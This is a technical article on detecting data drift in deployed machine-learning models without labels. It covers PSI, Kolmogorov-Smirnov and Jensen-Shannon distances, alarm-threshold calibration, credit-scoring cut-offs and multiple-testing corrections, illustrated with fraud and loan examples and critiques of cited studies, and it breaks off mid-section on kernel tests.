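# Detecting drift in deployed machine-learning models without labels, and why alarm thresholds fail after abrupt changes

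## How a monitor watches a model without labels

Drift detection checks whether the data a machine-learning model receives in use still resemble the data it was trained on. The model learns a relationship from past cases with known outcomes, such as which card payments were fraudulent, and applies it to new cases. That relationship normally stays fixed after deployment, while customers, criminals, patients and the surrounding software keep changing. Comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes would reveal the damage most directly, but many organisations cannot do this in time. They instead run a monitor, a program that measures how far recent data have moved from earlier data and raises an alarm when the movement passes a limit.

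In card fraud, labels arrive too late for a monitor to catch a new problem promptly by comparing predictions with them. A fraud model gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, and the bank blocks or reviews the payments that score highest. The label, which records whether a payment was fraudulent, usually comes from a cardholder who notices a strange charge and disputes it. Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019), of the fraud-detection company Feedzai, report in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* that labels can take weeks to arrive. *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, 2021) gives a delay of several months for some card fraud. An error rate computed today therefore measures how the model performed some weeks ago. If an attack starts tonight and the model misses it, the error rate won't rise until the disputes come in. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence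 Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval the blind period.

Relying on the labels that arrive early is risky, because the frauds that customers report within days may differ from the ones they overlook. Some labels never arrive. For example, a bank that refuses a loan because its model predicts default will not learn whether the applicant would have repaid. For some tasks, a company can pay people to label data. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs quotes an estimate that labeling 0.5% of daily tweets for hate speech would cost $50,000 a day and occupy 350 workers.

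### What can change, and what stays hidden

Write X for the inputs that the model receives about a case (the amount, the merchant, the hour) and Y for the outcome it predicts. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome, and it splits into two factors:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X) \times P(Y \mid X)$$

P(X) is the mix of cases that arrive. P(Y|X) is the chance of each outcome for a case with given inputs. *Concept drift* is any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. *Input drift*, also called covariate shift or virtual drift, is a change in P(X). *Real drift* is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same kind of payment now carries a different risk. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) divide the subject in the same way in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, and mention that some writers use "concept drift" for real drift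 alone.

Drift may be gradual or abrupt. According to Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, the accuracy of the product-availability model at Instacart, a grocery-delivery company, fell from 93% to 61% as shoppers began to stockpile during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Real drift can happen with no input drift at all. Suppose a gang discovers that night-time gift-card purchases get low scores and starts making them with stolen cards, in a month when honest customers happen to buy fewer. Everything else stays the same:

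| Month | Night-time gift cards, share of payments | Their model score | Fraud among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5% | 0.10 | 1% |
| April | 5% | 0.10 | 30% |

A label-free monitor can use only the first two columns of figures, and these have not changed. A more sensitive distance measure would not detect the change, because the score is a fixed function of the inputs. If P(X) and the model stay the same, so does the distribution of scores, along with every statistic computed from inputs and scores. Only the last column shows the change, and the bank will fill it in weeks later.

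Solozobov carried out this thought experiment on 590,540 real online payments, with a simple model trained on the first 30 days and monitored over five later windows of 30 days each. One run left the inputs unchanged but relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, until the fraud rate in the last window was 0.2%. The monitor's readings were identical to those on unaltered data in all five windows. This was certain in advance, because the monitor reads only inputs and scores, and the relabelling changed neither. But the model's F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises when more frauds are caught and falls when more honest payments are flagged, was 0.008 in the last window, against 0.142 without the relabelling. The experiment is best taken as a demonstration of how far a model's performance can fall while every reading looks normal.

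Real drift sometimes changes the inputs too. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen when some inputs are effects of the outcome. If none are, the way the outcome arises can change while P(X) stays the same. A loan applicant's income at the time of application is not a consequence of a later default, so a change in why people default will not show there. Fever is a consequence of infection, so a rise in infections is more likely to show in the inputs of a hospital model that uses temperatures. Real drift and input drift can also coincide. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) lists input drift and such mixtures as the only kinds that a detector can find without labels, and with a mixture the input part sets off the alarm.

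The opposite error, in which the monitor reacts to a change in the inputs that doesn't harm the model, is at least as common in practice. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observe in *Failing Loudly* that distributions shift constantly and that the changes are often benign. Solozobov's data include an example. A second run added random noise to three inputs and left the labels unchanged, and the monitor detected the shift in all five windows. In the first window, the model's F1 was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise. F1 dropped noticeably only under the much heavier noise of the last window, from 0.142 to 0.123.

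An alarm also doesn't show what to do next. Pinto and colleagues describe three events that can each shift a fraud model's scores. A popular sale item brings a rush of legitimate but unusual purchases, and the bank might want a more lenient model for a while. A fraud attack calls for a stricter one. An upstream software change empties a data field, and someone has to repair the software. The monitor detects a shift in all three cases, but a person has to find the cause.

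### The parts of a monitor

Most label-free monitors share the same basic design. Suppose the fraud model's monitor tracks the model's scores instead of each input separately. It then has only one number to follow per payment, the one the bank acts on. This creates another blind spot, because very different payments can have the same score, and the monitor would miss one group replacing another with the same scores. Rabanser and colleagues accept this risk for every method that condenses the inputs, because they guess that such swaps are rare unless somebody arranges them, as fraudsters may.

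The monitor compares a *target window*, the most recent data, with a *reference window*, the past data that count as normal. A fixed reference window, such as the scores from the month after the model's launch, keeps the same data until someone replaces them. A sliding reference window follows just behind the target window, so the monitor might compare today with the previous five days. The choice determines which changes the monitor detects. Suppose the average score rises by 0.001 a day. After 100 days, the difference from a fixed reference window is about 0.1, but the difference from the sliding one stays at about 0.003 and will probably never trigger an alarm.

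After an abrupt and lasting change, the difference measured against a fixed reference window jumps and stays high, so the alarms continue until someone resets the window. With a sliding reference window, the difference jumps, then shrinks as new data fill the window. Within six days, both the reference and recent windows hold only post-change data, and the alarms stop even if no one has dealt with the cause.

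Window length also matters. Short target windows react quickly but give noisy readings, and Pinto and colleagues found that the noise produced more false alarms, while very long windows could hide small changes. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) go further and argue that the drift a detector finds is a product of the chosen windows. In their example, the average of a stream climbs steadily from 0 to 10. If a detector splits the stream in the middle and compares the halves, as detectors often do, the averages differ by about 5, half the total rise. They conclude that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. That seems too strong when a bank's scores have doubled overnight, since any sensible pair of windows will show the jump. But it is a fair warning about slow change, where the measured amount of drift has no meaning unless the windows are specified.

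The monitor then computes a *distance* between the two windows, a number that is zero when their distributions match and grows as they diverge. It repeats the calculation as new data arrive, and the resulting series is the *drift signal*. Even when the population has not changed, the signal stays somewhat above zero, because two samples from the same population never match exactly. Whoever runs the monitor therefore chooses an *alarm threshold* that ordinary fluctuation rarely reaches, either a fixed number or a percentile of past signal values. The monitor raises an *alarm* when the signal exceeds this threshold.

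The fraud system also has a *decision threshold*, which is easy to confuse with the alarm threshold. The decision threshold applies to the score of a single payment. For example, the bank might block any payment that scores above 0.75. The alarm threshold applies to the drift signal, which describes thousands of payments at once. A release, when a new version replaces the model, can cause problems with both on the same day. Suppose the new version ranks payments exactly as the old one did but gives each a somewhat higher score. More payments now score above 0.75, so the bank blocks more customers. The drift signal also rises above the alarm threshold because the reference window still holds the old version's scores, even though customers and fraudsters have not changed their behavior.

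### Three distances on one pair of histograms

Three distances recur throughout the cases. Let p be the distribution in the reference window and q the distribution in the target window.

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance* works with cumulative shares. F(z) is the share of scores at or below z, and the distance is the largest gap between the two curves at any z:

$$D = \max_z \, |F_p(z) - F_q(z)|$$

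It lies between 0 and 1 and needs no bins. The other two, as monitors usually compute them, start from a histogram, with $p_i$ and $q_i$ as the shares of scores that fall in bin i. The *Population Stability Index*, or PSI, is the standard measure in credit scoring:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Every term is positive or zero, since the difference and the logarithm have the same sign. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that the index equals the sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, one in each direction. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p, $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, is a basic information-theory measure of how poorly q describes data that follow p. Swapping p and q can change its value, and adding both directions removes that asymmetry.

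The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \left[\, p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i} \right]$$

It is 0 when the histograms match and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.693, when they share no bin.

The table gives the two histograms for an example fraud model whose scores fall into four bins, along with each bin's contribution. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the relevant figure is the gap between the cumulative shares at the bin's upper edge.

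| Score | Reference share | Target share | Cumulative gap | PSI term | JSD term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.0182 | 0.0023 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0144 | 0.0018 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0347 | 0.0042 |
| **Distance** | | | **0.10** (largest) | **0.067** (sum) | **0.0083** (sum) |

The top row of the PSI column, for instance, is (0.60 − 0.50) × ln(0.60/0.50) = 0.10 × 0.182. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance could be higher than 0.10 if computed from the raw scores, since the largest gap may lie inside a bin. The PSI and the Jensen-Shannon divergence can be checked against each other. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, show that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about one eighth of the PSI when both windows come from the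 same population, and the approximation also holds for modest shifts. Here, the PSI of 0.067 divided by 8 is 0.0084.

The three numbers are on different scales, so an alarm threshold for one can't be used for another. They also respond to different parts of the score distribution. The top bin supplies more than half of the PSI, because the index uses ratios and the share of very high scores has doubled. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance comes from the low scores, where the most payments moved. The top bin matters most to the bank, which uses a decision threshold of 0.75 and now blocks 10% of payments instead of 5%. Yet the PSI is still below 0.10, which by the usual rule of thumb means little change, while 0.25 or more means significant change.

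The measures also differ in how they handle empty bins. If no payment in the target window had scored above 0.75, the last PSI term would contain a division by zero, leaving the index undefined. Analysts then merge bins or drop that term, but Ba considers neither satisfactory. The Jensen-Shannon divergence remains defined because the average $m_i$ is above zero whenever either window has a case in the bin; here that bin would contribute about 0.017. Ba favours it for sparse data for this reason, as do Karasan and Hekimoğlu. Otherwise, the choice of distance may matter less than one would expect. Pinto and colleagues tried the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and two related distances on fraud scores before settling on Jensen-Shannon. They found some of the alternatives noisier but saw no other substantial difference.

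### False alarms against delay

The remaining choice is how high to set the alarm threshold, which affects three quantities. The *false-alarm rate* is the chance that the monitor raises an alarm at any one check when nothing it is meant to catch has happened. The *expected time to a false alarm* is the average time the monitor runs before its first alarm if no change ever comes. The *detection delay* is the time between a change and the first alarm it causes. Whether an alarm is false depends on what the monitor is meant to catch. Statisticians count an alarm as false only if the distribution did not change, so they would call an alarm caused by a hot sale item a correct detection, but a fraud team that wants to hear only about a failing model would call it false. Changing the threshold cannot resolve that disagreement.

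If the false-alarm rate is the same at every check, say α, the expected time to a false alarm is 1/α checks (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2022, *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*). At 1% per daily check, the team would wait 100 days on average. The rule does not hold when the monitor recalculates the signal after every payment, because successive windows then overlap almost entirely and the readings hardly differ from one check to the next. A threshold that gives the first reading a 1% chance of a false alarm then gives later readings a smaller, unknown chance.

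To see the trade, assume one check a day on separate batches of data, and a drift signal that in quiet times follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. A change then lifts the average to 2. The arithmetic for three thresholds is as follows:

| Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate | Days to a false alarm | Days to catch the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 20 | 1.6 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 100 | 2.7 |
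| 3.09 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.3 |

*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in general terms, with lower thresholds catching changes sooner but raising more false alarms. Which row is best depends on two non-statistical figures, the cost of investigating an alarm and the cost of a day of undetected failure.

A monitor can get better terms by remembering. The one in the table judges each day afresh, so two days that both look slightly odd count for nothing. The cumulative-sum procedure, or CuSum, adds up the evidence from successive observations and raises an alarm once the total has risen far enough above its lowest past value. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review what is achievable. For any procedure whose expected time to a false alarm is at least γ observations, the average delay in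 the worst case cannot, for large γ, be much below

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{I}$$

where I is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data after the change and the data before it. The logarithm is good news. In their simulation the average of a noisy signal moves from 0 to 0.5, half a standard deviation, which makes I equal to 0.125. Each tenfold increase in the time to a false alarm then costs about 18 more observations of delay, however long that time already is. The denominator is less welcome, since a change half as large has a quarter of the divergence and takes four times as long to detect. CuSum also needs to know the distributions before and after the change, and the team behind a deployed model rarely knows what the next change will look like.

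A team can set the false-alarm rate in advance because it depends only on how the drift signal behaves when there is no drift, which the team can measure from past data. The team can't set the detection delay this way because it depends on a change that has not happened yet. Hinder and colleagues therefore advise controlling false alarms and accepting that a detector will miss very mild drift.

These calculations depend on how the signal behaves in quiet periods, which a release or an outside event can change. In the middle row of the table, for example, the signal might fluctuate one and a half times as widely after a release, with the same average. If the threshold stays at 2.33, the false-alarm rate rises to 6%, and a team that planned for one false alarm every 100 days gets one about every 17 days. If the fluctuations instead shrink by half, false alarms practically stop. However, a change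 that lifts the signal by only half as much as before, which stands out just as clearly from the new fluctuations, will go unnoticed for more than 200 days on average.

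## Fixed cut-offs: the Population Stability Index in credit scoring

Lenders have long used the same two alarm thresholds for every model. A credit-scoring model sorts borrowers into risk grades, and the lender learns only months or years later who defaulted. In the meantime, the lender uses the Population Stability Index (PSI) to compare the current distribution of borrowers across the grades with the distribution in the data used to build the model. By convention, a PSI between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model.

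### Where the cut-offs came from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index's name and cut-offs to Edward Lewis's 1994 book *An Introduction to Credit Scoring*. Lewis gave the cut-offs in an example and did not link them to a sample size, a number of grades or a false-alarm rate. Variants have since appeared, including those in *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, part of the documentation for the statistics package Minitab. There, a PSI of 0.1 indicates a moderate difference between two distributions and 0.2 indicates a severe one.

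*Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) mentions an audit by the Federal Reserve as a possible consequence of a high PSI. But the current US guidance does not prescribe the cut-offs, so a bank that uses others breaks no rule in it. For fifteen years the reference document was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter on model risk. Potgieter and colleagues list it among the supervisory texts that require the current population to resemble the one used to build the model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the letter on April 17, 2026, and the two other federal bank regulators issued the same text. The three regulators expect it to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. One of them, the FDIC, said that the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", according to RegReport's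 *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Other countries may be stricter about numbers. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Model Management Guidance* (2022), for example, has an appendix of numerical thresholds.

### What the index does when nothing has changed

How far the PSI stays above zero without drift depends on the number of cases and the number of bins. Let $s_i$ be the true share of bin i, and let the reference and target windows hold n and m cases. The difference between the two observed shares, $p_i - q_i$, averages zero and has variance $s_i(1-s_i)(1/n + 1/m)$. When the shares are close, $\ln(p_i/q_i)$ is roughly $(p_i - q_i)/s_i$, so each term of the PSI is roughly $(p_i - q_i)^2/s_i$. The average of that term is $(1-s_i)(1/n + 1/m)$. Adding up all r bins, whose true shares sum to 1, gives

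$$\text{average PSI without drift} \approx (r-1)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

Bilal Yurdakul and his doctoral adviser, Joshua Naranjo, worked out the whole distribution. As Ba states their result, for large samples without drift

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\mathrm{PSI} \;\sim\; \chi^2_{r-1}$$

The chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom describes the sum of r − 1 squared independent draws from a standard normal distribution. There are r − 1 degrees of freedom because the r shares sum to 1, so the last share follows from the others.

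If the reference window is very large, the factor in front of the PSI is m, the size of the new batch. With ten equal bins, a batch of 50 and no change in the data, 50 times the PSI follows a chi-square distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. That distribution has an average of 9, so the PSI averages 9/50 = 0.18. It exceeds 0.2 when the chi-square value exceeds 10, which happens 35% of the time. The same calculation gives the other rows below. The last column shows the threshold that would produce false alarms at 5% of checks.

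| Batch size | Average PSI | Chance above 0.10 | Chance above 0.20 | Chance above 0.25 | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 83% | 35% | 19% | 0.338 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 35% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.169 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 1.8% | about 0 | about 0 | 0.085 |
| 500 | 0.018 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.034 |

A fixed cut-off thus gives a different false-alarm rate for each batch size. With ten bins and two windows of equal size, a cut-off of 0.25 gives a 5% false-alarm rate when each window holds about 135 cases, and a cut-off of 0.10 does so when each holds about 340. Without drift, the PSI tends to decrease as sample size grows, although Minitab's documentation states that it tends to increase.

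The false-alarm rate in the first row rises sharply for a model with many inputs. Suppose a team monitors 14 inputs, each with ten equal bins and a cut-off of 0.2. A day passes without an alarm only if all 14 stay below the cut-off. If the inputs are independent, the chance of that is 0.65 to the 14th power, or about 0.2%, so the team gets a false alarm almost every day.

Small loan portfolios have the same problem. Potgieter and colleagues describe a South African portfolio of 50 borrowers in five grades, with ten expected in each. In one snapshot the grades hold 3, 8, 12, 13 and 14 borrowers, and the PSI is 0.227. In the next they hold 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14, and the PSI is 0.310. This one-borrower difference changes the recommended action from "investigate" to "rebuild the model".

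The chi-square law is a large-sample approximation, and with few cases it underestimates the false-alarm rate. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million data sets without drift for each of several sizes. With ten equal bins and 50 cases, the PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of them, compared with the 19% in the table. With 100 cases, it reached 0.25 in 0.86%, nearly three times the predicted rate. Ba repeats a common rule that each bin should have an expected count of at least 5, which 50 cases in ten equal bins only just meet.

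### Calibrated thresholds and what they miss

The obvious fix is to replace the cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25 with a threshold from the chi-square distribution, and Ba extends this to other distances. When the reference window is large and the batch has m observations, the Kullback-Leibler divergence times 2m, the PSI times m and the Jensen-Shannon divergence times 8m all follow the same chi-square distribution. For ten bins and a batch of 50, the 5% thresholds are therefore 0.169 for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, 0.338 for the PSI and 0.042 for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A simple sum of squared differences needs its own calibration because its distribution depends on the bin shares.

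The scaling has to match the comparison. If both windows are samples of equal size, the right factor is m/2, and using m instead raises far too many alarms. In Ba's simulations with five bins, the false-alarm rate was then about 32% rather than the expected 5%. Potgieter and colleagues do the reverse when they compare their own method with the calibrated PSI. They treat the reference shares as known but use the threshold for two samples of equal size, which is twice as high. This is why the calibrated PSI does not flag the portfolio that scored 0.310. With the scaling for a known reference, the statistic is 50 × 0.310 = 15.5, above even the 1% threshold of 13.3. Some of the insensitivity that they attribute to the calibrated index therefore comes from the threshold they used.

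With large samples, the old cut-offs can miss real shifts. In one of Ba's examples, a bank's chatbot receives 5,000 messages a week, and the share that ask about an account balance rises from 25% to 33%. The PSI is 0.036, which counts as "little change" under the rule of thumb. The scaled statistic is about 90, against a 5% threshold of 9.5, so chance cannot explain the shift. A second example is less convincing because Ba reports a PSI of 0.061, but the message counts give 0.20, which the rule of thumb would have flagged as a moderate change.

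The calibrated threshold only rules out chance, and with enough data, even differences too small to matter will exceed it. For a million borrowers in ten equal grades, a PSI of 0.00002 is statistically significant. Potgieter and colleagues criticise the fixed cut-offs because they seldom indicate that a new model is needed in large samples, even after a moderate shift. They simulated populations whose true PSI relative to the reference was 0.1, and with 500 cases the measured PSI almost never reached 0.25. This is a failure only if a true PSI of 0.1 is a good reason to rebuild a model, which it isn't under Lewis's convention.

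A lender therefore has to decide how large a shift it can tolerate. Potgieter and colleagues build their replacement for the PSI, the Population Resemblance Statistic, around a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable change in the share of any grade. The statistic is $\sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2/p_i$, which is close to the PSI when the shift is small. They derive two thresholds from the noncentral chi-square distribution, which applies when the population has shifted. They set the upper threshold so that the worst population within the tolerance would exceed it only 5% of the time, and the lower one so that a population shifted by twice the tolerance would fall below it only 10% of the time. Values between the two call for closer monitoring.

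A lender could choose the tolerance δ based on how large an error in its predicted default rate it can afford. If each grade's default probability stays the same, a shift within δ changes the portfolio's predicted default rate by at most δ times the sum of those probabilities. With five grades at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, the sum is 18.5%, so a tolerance of 2 percentage points per grade limits the change to 0.37 percentage points.

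Potgieter and colleagues instead recommend setting δ to a multiple of the sampling error, which undoes much of the benefit because the tolerance then shrinks as the portfolio grows. For 50 borrowers in five grades, the tolerance is 2 borrowers per grade, or 4 percentage points. For 10,000 customers in 20 categories, it is 15 customers per category, or 0.15 percentage points. In one portfolio of that size, the category counts range from 440 to 572, where 500 would be normal, and the PSI is 0.0045, yet the new statistic classifies the portfolio as needing a new model. Using the same tolerance for all sample sizes would serve their stated aim better.

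After deciding which shift matters, a team should check that its windows are large enough to reveal it. Ba advises against treating the absence of an alarm as evidence of stability unless the test has at least an 80% chance of detecting the smallest important shift. This chance is the test's *power*. In the chatbot example, with 5,000 messages in the reference window, Ba calculates that about 2,400 new messages are needed for a 90% chance of detecting a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.015, a PSI of about 0.03. That figure is for a stricter test that Ba also develops, and the chi-square test would need only about 570. Ba's simulated detection rates are less useful for planning because some contradict the theory. For a divergence of 0.005 and 1,000 cases per window, the simulation table gives a power of 11%, while the chi-square law in the same paper implies about 40%.

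### Many inputs at once

Even a well-calibrated threshold gives too many false alarms when a monitor applies it to every input of a model. With 14 independent inputs and a false-alarm rate of 5% for each, 51% of checks produce at least one false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, so each of the 14 inputs gets 0.05/14, or 0.36%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at a given check at or below 5%, but it doesn't account for repeating the check day after day. It also makes the monitor less likely to detect a real shift in any of the inputs.

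Ba recommends the *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which controls a different quantity, the expected share of false alarms among the inputs it flags. It starts from each input's p-value, the probability of a reading at least as extreme if nothing had changed. The steps are:

1. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with kα/K, where α is the tolerated share, such as 5%.
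3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this limit, and flag the inputs with the k smallest p-values.

Ba's example has 50 tests, so the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. The sixth p-value, 0.002, is below its limit of 0.006. The seventh, 0.008, is above its limit of 0.007, and none of the later ones passes, so the procedure flags six inputs. Ba writes that Bonferroni would have flagged only one. But the fifth p-value is 0.0001, so five of the listed values are below the Bonferroni limit of 0.001. The procedure therefore flags only one more input than Bonferroni would.

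Ba also simulates 20 inputs, of which 5 have really drifted:

| Procedure | False share among flagged inputs | Drifted inputs found |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26% | 99.8% |
| Bonferroni | 0.1% | 61% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 4.8% | 91% |

The direction of the result is right, but the sizes are doubtful. Without a correction, the 15 undrifted inputs would produce an average of 0.75 false alarms alongside 5 correct ones, so about 11% of alarms would be false. The simulated shift is also so large for windows of 1,000 cases that, under the chi-square distribution, the Bonferroni correction should also detect nearly all of the drifted inputs. Benjamini-Hochberg's advantage would appear with smaller shifts.

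The choice between Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg matters less than it appears from the table if the monitor rarely raises alarms. When no input has drifted, every flagged input is a false alarm, so limiting the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs to 5% also limits the chance of any alarm to 5%, as Bonferroni does. Benjamini-Hochberg helps when several inputs drift together, for instance after a software fault, and someone needs a fuller list of them. Its stated guarantee is for independent tests, but the inputs of one model are seldom independent.

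### Five detectors on thirty quiet days

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tests how often such monitors raise false alarms in practice. The experiment uses the Adult Income data, a standard set of US census records with 14 inputs and about 30,000 people after Singh removed incomplete records. Each run simulates 30 days without drift. Once a day, the monitor compares a random batch with a fixed reference, and Singh counts the days with an alarm. The batches range from 50 to 500 people in steps of 50, and Singh runs each setting five times with different random seeds.

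Singh tested five detectors. Two of them, the PSI and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, compare one input at a time. The PSI used ten bins and a cut-off of 0.2. Two others compare all inputs jointly. Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD) measures whether people in the batch resemble each other more than they resemble people in the reference, and Least-Squares Density Difference (LSDD) estimates the gap between the probability densities of the batch and the reference. The last detector, adversarial validation, trains a classifier to tell the batch from the reference and raises an alarm when the classifier's AUC reaches 0.6. The AUC is the chance that the classifier correctly ranks a random pair of cases, one from each set, and guessing gives 0.5.

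In further runs, Singh added real drift by gradually raising the ages in the data over ten days, for a total increase of 5 to 20 years, and recorded the share of those days on which each detector raised an alarm. The table gives averages over the five seeds, and the drift results are for batches of 200.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batch of 50 | False-alarm days in 30, batch of 200 | Drift days caught, 5 years | Drift days caught, 20 years | Days to first alarm, 20 years |
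|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% | 2.6 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% | 2.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% | 3.6 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% | none |
| Adversarial | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% | 6.4 |

Singh recommends KS as the default, and at this batch size it offers the best mix of few false alarms and quick detection. The PSI caught the smallest shift more often than KS but raised eight times as many false alarms. MMD missed every shift, which Singh attributes to the default settings of its kernel, the function that measures how similar two people are.

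The PSI counts fall steeply as the batches grow, as the chi-square law predicts, but they do so at much larger batch sizes than predicted. The predictions below assume 14 independent inputs with ten equal bins each.

| Batch size | Predicted alarm days in 30 | Singh's alarm days in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.003 | 1.6 |

Dependence between the inputs cannot explain the gap. At a batch size of 100, each input has a 1.8% chance of an alarm, so 14 inputs can produce alarms on at most 25% of days, or 7.5 days in 30, however the inputs are related. Errors in the chi-square approximation for small samples are not enough to explain the gap either. Even if they tripled the alarm rate for each input, the prediction would rise only to about 16 days.

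A likely reason is sparse categories, though Singh does not report which inputs set off the alarms. The census records include country of origin, which has about 40 values. The United States accounts for roughly nine people in ten, so no one can divide this input into ten equal bins, and many of the other countries are very rare. If a category makes up 0.5% of the reference, a batch of 100 contains nobody from it 61% of the time, which leaves the PSI undefined. Software often avoids this by replacing the zero with a small number. With 0.0001, the empty category adds 0.019 to the PSI, and eleven such categories together exceed 0.2 without any drift. With 0.000001, each adds 0.043 and five are enough, so the alarm depends on a constant that a programmer chose for convenience. Haas and Sibbald, in *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator*, offer a variant of the index that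 remains numerically stable. Merging rare categories before monitoring begins is a simpler remedy.

Singh concludes that the PSI is suitable once batches exceed about 200 people, but that number is specific to these data and this cut-off. The PSI raised no false alarms in batches of 300 or more because the cut-off stays at 0.2 while ordinary fluctuation shrinks as batches grow. This does not show that the PSI works well at those sizes. For a batch of 500 and ten equal bins, 0.2 is about six times the threshold that would give a 5% false-alarm rate, and Singh did not test whether the PSI still detects drift at that size. The KS test had between 0 and 0.4 false-alarm days at every batch size. Singh describes this as persistent fluctuation, but a calibrated test should have a roughly constant false-alarm rate.

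Singh's results do not support the paper's conclusions about the Bonferroni correction. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms but weakened detection. The tables list the same false-alarm counts with and without the correction, for all three detectors that received it and at all ten batch sizes. The drift results cover only the uncorrected versions, so they cannot show whether the correction weakened detection. Singh also gives the corrected significance level, 0.05/14, as about 0.007, when it is about 0.0036.

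Over all batch sizes and seeds, each detector ran for 1,500 simulated days. KS raised an alarm on 11 of them, LSDD on 17 and MMD on 9. A daily false-alarm rate of 5% would have produced about 75 alarms, and a rate of 0.7% about 10, so both sets of rows probably come from runs at the level of 0.007. If so, the low false-alarm counts of these three detectors are not results for the usual 5% level, and the comparison with the PSI makes them look better than it should.

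Singh drew the drift-free batches at random from the reference data, so they differ from it only by sampling noise. Live loan applications and payments also vary with weekends, paydays and marketing campaigns, so a team monitoring them should expect more false alarms than the experiment produced.

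## Detectors that watch the inputs: results on real data streams

On live data, a detector has to distinguish a lasting change from these ordinary fluctuations. Label-free detectors differ mainly in whether they compare single features, whole rows, or numbers that a model computes from the rows.

### One feature at a time

The simplest detectors test each feature separately, often with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. Repeating the ordinary test after every payment is slow, because it goes through all the values in both windows again for the sake of one new value. The *incremental KS test*, which Denis dos Reis and three colleagues published in 2016, avoids most of this work:

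1. It keeps the values from both windows in one search tree, ordered by size.
2. Each reference value counts as +1/n and each target value as −1/m, where n and m are the window sizes. The sum of these counts up to any value z is the gap between the two cumulative curves at z.
3. Each node of the tree stores the largest and smallest running sums in its branch, so the top node always gives the largest gap, which is the KS distance.
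4. When a payment arrives, the test updates only the nodes between the changed values and the top, typically 10 to 20 levels for 2,000 values.

The result is exactly the ordinary KS distance, so the incremental test has the same main weakness. A test that looks at one column at a time cannot detect a change in how the columns go together. Suppose a bank's payments fall into four groups:

| | Day | Night |
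|---|---|---|
| March, large payments | 40% | 10% |
| March, small payments | 10% | 40% |
| April, large payments | 10% | 40% |
| April, small payments | 40% | 10% |

In both months, half the payments are large and half come at night, so the distance is zero for each column. Yet 60% of the payments would have to change groups to turn March's data into April's. More data would not help detect this change, because each column has the same distribution in both months. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which feature-by-feature KS tests did little better than chance when only the correlation between features changed.

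### Whole rows at once

Kernel tests such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which missed every shift in Singh's experiment, compare complete rows. The usual Gaussian kernel k(x, y) is 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by its width. MMD combines the average similarities within and between the windows:

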